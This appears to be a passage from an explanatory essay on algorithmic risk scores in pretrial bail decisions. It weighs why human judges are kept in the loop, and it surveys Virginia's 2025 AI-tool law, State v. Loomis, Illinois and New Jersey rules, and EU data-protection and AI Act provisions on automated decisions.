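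Huq doubts that people always feel more respected when a human judges them. A hurried official may take a dislike to the defendant, who has to hear a powerful stranger discuss his flaws in public. A machine is at least impersonal, and Huq mentions a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Those users had chosen the chatbot, however, and it could not jail them. David Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, mentions research in which people saw human judges as fairer than AI judges. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on Huq's article, suggests that such preferences for human judges may fade in time.

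Courts have some reason to respect the preference while it lasts, but only a modest one when jail time is at stake. Dale would probably rather have a machine that sends him home than a person who sets bail he can't pay.

### Someone who answers for the result

Because a judge signs the order, voters, reporters and higher courts know whom to ask about it, and voters can remove a judge who is elected. Under full automation, the people who wrote the rule would have to answer for it, and they might have moved on to other jobs by the time something went wrong.

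This is a real advantage of judges, but it can bias them toward detention, because they answer mainly for the people they release, while needless detention stays hidden. The study of judges before elections suggests that fear of blame can lead them to jail more people without much benefit to the public. Having a named official helps only if someone also asks that official about the people who stayed in jail.

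It is also unfair to blame someone for a result they could not control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents in complex automated systems and the media coverage that followed. Elish compares a person who works with an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person can absorb the blame for the system's failure, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography in industry.

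A bail judge could easily be blamed for an error she had no practical chance of catching. Suppose a clerk enters someone else's missed court dates in a defendant's record, and the judge has two minutes and a report that rates him "high risk". She sets bail, he goes to jail, and the mistake is discovered a month later. The county can say that the tool is only advisory and that the judge made the decision, so she takes the blame and the county changes nothing.

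Blame can also shift away from the judge. Judge Hall used scores to deflect victims' criticism, and Albright thinks Kentucky's judges shared the blame for releases with the legislature. In both situations, the defendant may not find anyone who made the decision and accepts responsibility for it.

### Someone who could be in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the argument that humans catch machines' mistakes to "wear thin" as technology improves. They want a reason for human judges that would survive even if machines judged better. Roughly, it is this:

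1. In a democracy, citizens govern themselves as equals.
2. When one citizen judges another, they remain equals only if, in some meaningful sense, they could have been in each other's places.
3. A machine can never be in a defendant's place.
4. So a machine should not judge a citizen, however accurate it is.

They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants.

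Their main example is the criminal jury, which fits the argument better than a bail judge does. Police could arrest a judge for shoplifting, but she is far less likely than Dale to spend a week in jail because she couldn't pay $500. Many bail judges therefore don't qualify if a meaningful reversal of roles requires a realistic chance of being in the other person's position. If it requires only that the same law apply to both, judges qualify, but so do the legislators who write a formula, since a court could apply it to them too. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that a legislator never has to face a particular defendant and think "there but for the grace of god", but the Utah judges, who decide from a screen, don't have to either.

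Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that human judges should be open to the same treatment as the people they judge, but argues that this requirement serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in some other way. For example, if the worry is that a judge who can never go to jail will be careless about sending others there, a state could guard against that directly by capping the number of people a machine may detain.

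That is a good reply to someone who values reversible roles for their effects, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that judgment by an equal matters in itself. That person still has to say how much harm they would accept to keep it. In the mid-Atlantic city, following the tool's ranking would have prevented about 300 missed court dates and new arrests a year with the same number of people in jail. Some people would give up that reduction to keep human judges, but the victims of the new crimes might not.

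### Mercy and unusual facts

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that judges who could be in the defendant's place can show mercy. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. Huq objects that nobody has a right to mercy, so it is an odd basis for a right to a human decision, and that criminal courts already show little of it.

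Mercy, in the strict sense, means sparing someone a punishment they deserve. It has almost no place before trial, because no court has yet decided that Dale deserves any punishment. A defendant more often needs someone to notice that jail would be unusually harmful in this case.

The earlier comparison of harms shows why a risk score can't do this. Suppose a county considers a jail stay a quarter as bad as a new arrest, so it jails people whose risk of a new arrest is above 25 percent. One woman has a 40 percent risk, but she also has a newborn baby, and jailing her would do twice the usual harm. Her threshold should therefore be 50 percent, and she should go home. The tool estimates only her risk, so somebody else has to judge how much harm jail would do.

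Huq thinks that machines are good at prediction but unfit for decisions with an ethical component, and he lists bail among the predictive decisions that suit them. But choosing between jail and release also requires a judgment about harm. By his own standard, people must make that judgment, either in advance for everyone or case by case. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, make the related argument that the flaws of human judgment are not enough to justify using machines. Decisions about people, they write, involve "special emotional and moral considerations".

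A judge who is free to be lenient is usually also free to be harsh. Huq gives the example of federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and almost doubled in some places. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq concedes that differences between judges are not always mistakes, because whether they are depends on what punishment is for. He also cites studies in which probation officers made a risk tool's predictions less accurate by overriding it.

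A court could limit the damage by letting judges be more lenient than a rule but not harsher. Huq objects that one-way review also does harm, because some people whom the algorithm rightly marked for detention will go free and commit serious crimes. He is right, but some people will commit serious crimes under any system of release, including automatic release. The court has to weigh those crimes against the jail stays that the leniency prevents.

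### A right to a better machine

Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". A person could challenge a tool in court for relying on flawed data or performing below industry standards. Judges and engineers would then improve the tool for everybody. His example is Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes. The city dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents, and the human choices that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

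In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees that this right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, but wants to replace it with other forms of human involvement "before, after, and above the loop". For bail, this could mean that local people choose the cut-offs in public before the tool is used, defendants can challenge its results afterward, and an auditor can suspend it.

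Defendants would badly need that chance to challenge a result. If Dale is in jail because his record lists someone else's missed court dates, an audit next spring will not help him. The tool could be perfectly calibrated on average and still be wrong about him. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, in addition to oversight of whole systems. Huq worries that reviewing individual cases uses up resources that could improve the tool. That worry is reasonable for millions of housing applications, but it is much weaker when a person is in jail and one phone call could show that the record is wrong.

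A person released by rule does not need a human decision, so Huq's case is strong for programs like Kentucky's. But when a rule would detain someone, the chance to correct a mistake the same night is a good reason to require a human who can order release, at least until some other arrangement can correct mistakes as quickly.

### A human who makes a bad tool acceptable

Governments often respond to doubts about an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some emphasize that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green, who ran the experiment with Yiling Chen described earlier, finds two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these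 policies require. Second, by promising that oversight anyway, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

A promise of human review can mean little in practice. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to use generative AI in disputes over unemployment benefits. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would review. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed would only have to sign, while one who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy.

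A referee with five minutes to review a file that takes three hours to read properly would get most of their knowledge of the case from the software they are checking. Green made a similar complaint about people who check automated bans of Gmail accounts. In *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), a news item from the University of Michigan's Ford School, he notes that they "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

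Green's argument doesn't fit bail judges perfectly. They ignore tools more often than they obey them, so there is less danger that they will sign whatever the tool recommends. But a judge who ignores a tool out of habit doesn't catch its errors either. And supporters of risk scores do use judges to reassure people when they say that no court should detain anyone on a score alone, which is reassuring only if the judge has other grounds for detention.

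Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. The demand for evidence is sensible, and a trial like the one in Dane County could provide it. California's vote on Proposition 25 was hard to interpret, which suggests that public approval is a less reliable safeguard.

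### What is the judge there to do?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers put people into automated systems without deciding what purpose those people should serve. They call one common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker notices that an algorithm lacks some human ability, adds a human, and assumes the pair will have the strengths of both. But the combination has its own problems, as when a rushed judge turns to the score because he or she has no time to read the file.

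Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human might have. Each has a counterpart in a bail court:

| Role | What the judge would do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch a wrong record, an unusual fact or a biased result |
| Resilience | Keep the court working when the software fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Treat the defendant as someone worth hearing |
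| Accountability | Answer for the result |
| Stand-in | Show the public that a person took part |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in the job |
| Interface | Explain the tool's output to the defendant |

A judge who rules on 45 people in a row by video can fill the stand-in role without doing anything to correct the tool. Some roles also conflict. Friction helps when the state wants to jail someone, because it forces officials to spend effort on the case, but it harms low-risk people who are waiting to go home. Kentucky's program of release without a judge removes friction from those releases and keeps it for all other decisions.

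Crootof and colleagues disagree with one another about how good machines are, but they agree that lawmakers should regulate the whole system of person and machine, as they do with railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices. For a bail court, this would mean rules about the length of the docket and the layout of the report, as well as about who signs the order.

### Signs that a judge really decides

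An observer can't see into a judge's mind, but can check whether she has what she would need to disagree with a score.

The judge needs time and information besides the score. No fixed number of minutes works as a standard, because an undisputed release can be quick. It is a bad sign if hearings that end in jail are as short as those that end in release, or if the judge announces bail before the defense has spoken. It is also a bad sign if the file contains only a charge and a risk band, because the judge then has almost nothing to weigh against the band.

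She must also be able to depart from the recommendation without suffering for it. Nevada's plan fails here because disagreeing starts an investigation, and a referee with a pile of cases will soon notice that it is easier to sign. An observer at a bail hearing could look for smaller versions of this problem, such as a one-click approval next to an override that needs a typed page or a supervisor's consent. Presumptive use deliberately makes departures harder, but even then a judge who has given an adequate reason should face no further trouble.

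If judges must give reasons only when they depart from the score, following it is the easy choice, and the record doesn't show why they followed it. A judge should therefore record a reason either way. One sentence can be enough if it is about the particular defendant, such as "He texted the witness on Tuesday." A judge who says only "high risk, $5,000" or repeats the same phrase all morning hasn't given a reason. Restating a pending case and a missed court date adds nothing, because the score already counts them.

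The defense needs the inputs to the score early enough to review them with the client. In a three-minute hearing, the clearest sign that the check has failed is that the lawyer first learns the score when the judge reads it out, or that the defendant has no lawyer. A court could also measure how well the check works. Suppose an audit of 1,000 reports finds 50 that include someone else's conviction or missed court date. If lawyers or judges corrected two of those 50 at the hearing, the check caught 4 percent of such errors.

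It is harder for someone watching from the public benches to see whether a judge gets feedback on her decisions. She normally hears about a released person again only if something goes wrong, perhaps from a newspaper. She should get regular figures on everyone she releases, including the many who came back to court. Nobody can know how the people she jailed would have behaved, but the court can show her how similar people behaved when other judges released them. An easy test is to ask her what share of the people she released last year missed court. If she has no idea, she can't know whether her departures from the score are any good.

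Finally, the court should publish how often each judge overrides the tool, with separate figures for recommendations to release and to detain. In the mid-Atlantic city, a combined figure would not have shown how much more often judges overrode recommendations to detain. Without published override rates, outsiders who see only short hearings can't tell a judge who weighs the score from one who always follows it.

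Even when a court publishes how often a judge follows the algorithm's recommendations, the rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. A judge who follows 98 percent of them may be deferring automatically or may simply agree with them. The court can find out by withholding the recommendation in a random share of cases. If her decisions match the hidden recommendation 70 percent of the time, seeing it changes at least 28 decisions in every 100, and the court should examine whether those changes help. A high override rate proves little by itself, since a judge can reject every recommendation to release people on gun charges without considering the individual cases.

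A judge who passes all these tests may still predict badly. The mid-Atlantic judges had real power to override their tool, but most of them got worse results by overriding it than they would have by following it.

### The judge doesn't need a score

A judge can listen to Dale, answer for the decision and take account of his new job without seeing his score, and could in principle be in his position. These are reasons to have a judge, but a court could act on them and still drop the tool. Justifying the score requires evidence that judges decide better with it. Utah's trial provides some, at least for people who want fewer defendants to face cash bail, but Dane County's interim results provide none.

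A score can even interfere with the work the judge is there to do. In a four-minute hearing, a judge who spends one minute on the risk report loses a quarter of her time for listening. A "high risk" rating also makes releasing the mother of a newborn more dangerous for the judge's career. Green argues that some decisions should stay solely human. When a policy defends an algorithm by stressing the need for human discretion, it raises the question of whether pretrial release is one of those decisions.

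A low score, though, can make a nervous judge more willing to be lenient. A court could try to keep that benefit by having the judge decide first and showing her the score only if she is about to jail someone the tool rates low risk. She would have to reconsider the cases where she is most likely to be jailing someone needlessly, and she would decide the rest without seeing a score.

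## What does the law require of the human?

To keep a person in charge, some laws limit how much weight a risk score can carry, some require only that a person take part, and a few specify what that person must know or write down. One way to compare these laws is to imagine a judge who signs the orders but follows the score every time without thinking, and so adds nothing to the tool.

### Four versions of a Virginia law

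In 2025, a short bill in Virginia went through four versions, which gave judges different duties. Its sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, wanted to stop courts from relying too heavily on AI tools, which he considered often biased and opaque. He wanted human judgment to "remain central", according to Pope's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session*.

The first version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) defined "human oversight" as a process in which a qualified person "reviews and approves" a tool's output before anyone uses it in a decision. A court would have had to record what the tool recommended and the reason for accepting, modifying or rejecting it. But the bill prohibited relying solely on a recommendation "without documented human oversight", so a judge who documented the oversight could apparently rely on the recommendation alone.

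Four days after Hayes introduced the bill in the Virginia General Assembly, a House committee proposed a substitute. The substitute allowed a tool's output to inform a decision but not to be its "sole basis", and required a human to make the final decision. It also removed the original bill's duty to record reasons.

Both houses of the Virginia General Assembly then passed *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), which kept the limit in different words. It required the judge or other official responsible for a decision to make that decision, and not to do so "solely on the basis of" a tool's recommendation or prediction.

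Governor Glenn Youngkin sent the bill back with amendments that removed the word "solely". The final law, the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), still requires the responsible official to make the decision, but adds only that nobody may make it "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The House accepted the governor's changes 96 to 0 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to the legislation tracker Plural Policy (2025). The law took effect in July 2025, and its wording was unchanged in June 2026.

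| Version | What the judge must do | A judge who always follows the score |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | Review and approve the output, and record why | Complies if she writes down a reason each time |
| House substitute, and the bill both houses passed | Make the decision, and not rely on the output alone | Breaks the law if the score is her only ground |
| As enacted | Make the decision, with a human involved | Probably complies |

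Legislators may not have noticed how much the last change mattered. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), a guide for members voting on the amendments, described it as "clarifying language regarding a human decision-maker". The guide also reported that the governor had removed the right to challenge the use of a tool, but the final law still lets defendants raise any legally permitted objection to the use of a tool's recommendation or prediction.

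### Weight and presence

Suppose a judge jails a man after reading only the words "high risk." Her order would have been unlawful under the bill that both houses passed, because she had no ground for it besides the score. It is probably lawful under the final law, because a human was involved.

A defense lawyer could still argue that a judge who merely signs what the tool recommends has not "made" the decision, as the law requires. That reading is reasonable, but the earlier version contained both this requirement and a ban on relying solely on a tool. The legislature removed the ban and kept the requirement, which suggests that it did not intend the requirement to prohibit such reliance.

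The ban would also have been weak, because the judge could have complied by adding that the man has a pending case, which the score already counts. A ban on relying solely on a score has force only if the judge must state a second ground that is independent of the score. No Virginia version required both a stated reason and a second ground. The first required only the stated reason, and the next two required only the second ground.

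Close observers of the law can miss the distinction. MultiState, a company that tracks state policy, still describes the Virginia law as prohibiting decisions made "solely on the basis of" a tool's output.

The law covers any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyzes data and generates recommendations or predictions. That almost certainly includes the PSA, even though a clerk could work out the scores by hand. The law applies to release as well as detention, so a county could not use software to release people without an official's involvement. A program like Kentucky's might be allowed if state law gave pretrial officers the power to release people.

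### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on risk scores, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerned sentencing in Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including one for trying to flee the police. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret and partly because the scores described groups of offenders instead of him.

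The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. A judge may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also include a warning to judges about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its formula and doubts about how it rates minority offenders.

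This is stricter than a ban on relying solely on a score, because the other factors must justify the sentence on their own. A judge who always follows the score could not give "high risk" as her only reason. But she could probably cite the defendant's criminal record, which judges have always considered at sentencing, even though it also raised the score.

The case also shows that the limit is hard to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Nobody can check such a claim about a single case, and a judge who has seen a score may wrongly believe that it made no difference. The researchers in Dane County and Utah could measure a score's influence only because they withheld it in some cases.

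*Loomis* does not settle what judges may do before trial, even in Wisconsin. Some of the court's concerns about COMPAS, which was not designed for sentencing, also apply less to the PSA. The PSA's formula is public, and its makers designed it for pretrial decisions.

### Illinois and New Jersey

Illinois law requires pretrial detention decisions to be individualized. No single factor may be the only reason for detaining someone, and a risk tool may not be the sole basis for denying release. If a court uses a tool, it must give the defense the scoring system, and the defendant can challenge the tool's validity.

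The Illinois rule is stronger than similar wording would be on its own because the same law also places a heavy burden of proof on the prosecutor and requires the judge to put the reasons for detention in writing. An appeals court can check whether those reasons include anything besides the score. A judge who automatically jailed every high scorer would have trouble complying unless prosecutors happened to bring enough evidence in each case.

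The Illinois rule also restricts judges only when they deny release. The Virginia House substitute, by contrast, would have made it unlawful to release someone solely because of a low score, which would have hindered a use of the tools that even some of their critics accept.

New Jersey gives the tool more influence. Judges there must consider the recommendation that pretrial staff produce with the PSA. A judge who departs from it when choosing a method of release or setting conditions must explain why in the release order, but the statute does not require a similar explanation from a judge who follows it. This mild form of presumptive use makes it easy for judges to follow the score every time.

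Detention in New Jersey is harder to order. The prosecutor must request it, and the judge must find by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough. A court rule originally let judges treat a recommendation against release as enough evidence to overcome the usual presumption in favor of release. In *State v. Mercedes* (2018), the state's supreme court held that when staff recommend against release because of the type of charge, the recommendation cannot justify detention by itself, except for the few very serious charges for which the statute presumes detention.

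### Europe's rule on automated decisions

European Union (EU) Directive 2016/680 governs how police, prosecutors and criminal courts handle personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. But a state can authorize such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

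Article 11's prohibition would therefore still allow a country to pass a law under which software jails Dale for scoring 14 points, as long as he can then ask for a person to intervene. But he could not be held this way for long under the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires the authorities to bring an arrested person promptly before a judge.

Article 11 mainly addresses harm to the person, so it leaves more room for automatic release than Virginia's law does. Release significantly affects a person, so a strict reading of the article might cover it. But the person released has no reason to object, and a country could remove any doubt by authorizing the practice.

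If a judge always follows the score, it is unclear whether the decision is based "solely" on it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar words in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise companies could avoid the law by having an employee sign whatever the software recommended.

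If courts applied this reasoning to bail, a judge's signature alone would not make the decision human. That would be a much stronger protection than Virginia's. But the case was about credit, and a bail judge who holds a hearing considers more than a bank clerk who reads a credit score.

In an earlier case, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice considered software that searches airline passengers' data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that, under this ruling, a person must individually review every match by non-automated means and use objective criteria to identify false positives. A judge who approved every match without checking it would not meet this requirement.

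### The EU ban on predicting crimes

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, separately bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their reliability or behavior. Recital 42, in the Act's preamble, gives nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics.

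An exception covers AI that supports a "human assessment of the involvement of a person in a criminal activity" that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. For example, police could use AI to help investigate two men they suspect of planning an armed robbery because the men have been trying to buy guns online. The police could not use it to pick out future robbers by age, address and marital status.

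At first, the exception seems not to fit pretrial release. A judge at a bail hearing is mostly asking what Dale will do next, which is what the tool predicts. Security footage of him taking goods from a shop is good evidence that he was involved in a theft last week, but much weaker evidence that he will steal again next month.

The Commission nevertheless places pretrial tools outside the ban. One of its examples is a judge who uses an AI risk tool at a detention hearing for someone accused of a serious crime. The tool's training data covers the criminal histories, age groups, social behavior, income and employment of people in similar cases. The Commission reasons that once there is a reasonable suspicion against someone, the assessment of that person already rests on objective facts.

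On this reading, the ban stops the police from using AI to single out Dale's neighbor, who has not been arrested, based only on his profile. But once the police reasonably suspect Dale of shoplifting, a court may use a tool to predict whether he will commit another crime. If the two men pose the same risk, this is the unequal treatment Sandra Mayson objects to.

A judge who always follows the score would probably not trigger the ban either. A lawyer could argue that there is no human assessment for the tool to support, but the suspicion that led to the arrest may satisfy the exception. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

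### High-risk systems

An AI tool that the ban does not cover can still be "high-risk", a category that the AI Act permits but regulates. This category includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat criminal courts as law enforcement authorities for this purpose, and list a court's tool for assessing the risk of reoffending as an example of a high-risk system.

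Courts cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a judge make the final decision. The draft says that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system's purpose makes it high-risk. The Act exempts some minor uses, such as software that only prepares a file for a person to assess, but never if the system profiles people. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that scores young suspects in police custody. It is high-risk even though officials also consider other information and make the final decision.

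The Act also requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the competence, training and authority to understand its limits, interpret its output, resist automation bias, and intervene or stop using it. If a judge follows every score because she does not know what "high risk" means, her court has not met these requirements. But a well-trained judge who understands the score could still follow it every time without breaking any obvious rule.

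These duties are useful partly because a tool can be badly wrong for reasons its user can't easily see. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that it had misjudged risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. The Dutch justice ministry then told the service to fix the tool or stop using it.

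### Where the PSA would fall

The PSA might not count as AI under the EU's AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people. The finished PSA is a fixed points table, but its makers used statistics to choose the weights, so a lawyer could argue either side. A machine learning model like the one Kleinberg and colleagues tested on New York's bail cases would clearly be covered.

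If the PSA does count, it is probably high-risk and not banned. It scores people almost entirely by profiling them, using their age, charge and record to predict their conduct. But courts use it only after an arrest, so it would fall under the exception as the Commission reads it.

The draft guidelines are unclear about whether tools that rely on criminal records are high-risk. Under one passage, a tool that relies solely on past criminal behavior seems not to be high-risk, but under another, assessing such behavior is enough to make a tool high-risk. The PSA uses age and the current charge as well as criminal history, so it should be high-risk on either reading.

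If a court used only the score for failure to appear, the rule about reoffending might not apply, because missing court is not always a crime. The tool would probably still be high-risk, since the Act has another category for profiling people during a criminal prosecution.

### When the EU rules apply

The ban on predicting crimes from profiling alone has applied since February 2, 2025. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They are now due to apply to tools of this kind from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

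Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply if a high-risk system is in service before the new date and its design doesn't change significantly. A court that began using a tool in November 2027 could therefore wait more than two and a half years before anyone had to show that its judges were trained to oversee it.

### Which arrangements are legal?

| Arrangement | Virginia | Illinois | EU, under Article 11 |
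|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Presumptive use | Allowed if an official makes the decision | Allowed for release; detention needs other grounds | Allowed if the judge really can depart from the score |
| One-way automation | Needs an official's involvement | The sole-basis rule does not forbid it | Probably allowed |
| Full automation | Forbidden | Forbidden for detention | Forbidden unless national law authorizes it, with safeguards |

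Whether a judge could apply Slobogin's presumption in favor of detaining high scorers depends partly on the wording of the state's statute. Virginia's law on AI tools would not prohibit it, as long as a judge made each decision. Illinois's statute forbids detaining someone based on the score alone, so the presumption could not justify detention if neither side offered other evidence.

American constitutional law also limits automated detention. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the Supreme Court required a judicial officer to find probable cause before the state can hold an arrested person for long. That ruling concerns evidence of the alleged crime, so a state could follow it and still let a formula assess the risk of release. But when the Court upheld detention for dangerousness in *Salerno*, it relied partly on the federal law's safeguards, including a hearing at which the defendant has a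 lawyer and can cross-examine witnesses. A system that let a formula alone decide who is detained until trial would be hard to defend under that decision.

None of these laws requires a court to show that its judges decide better with a tool than without it. Lawmakers regulate the tool and the judge separately. Illinois requires regular validation, and a 2019 California law, Senate Bill 36, requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years. Validation usually means checking whether people with high scores miss court or are rearrested more often than people with low scores, and a tool could pass that check without improving judges' decisions.

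In Dane County, the judge took part in every decision, could depart from the PSA and had other information about each defendant, which would satisfy most of these laws. Yet in the interim results, seeing the PSA did not noticeably reduce the judge's errors. No law discussed here would have required the county to test whether the PSA reduced errors, or to stop using it after seeing these results.
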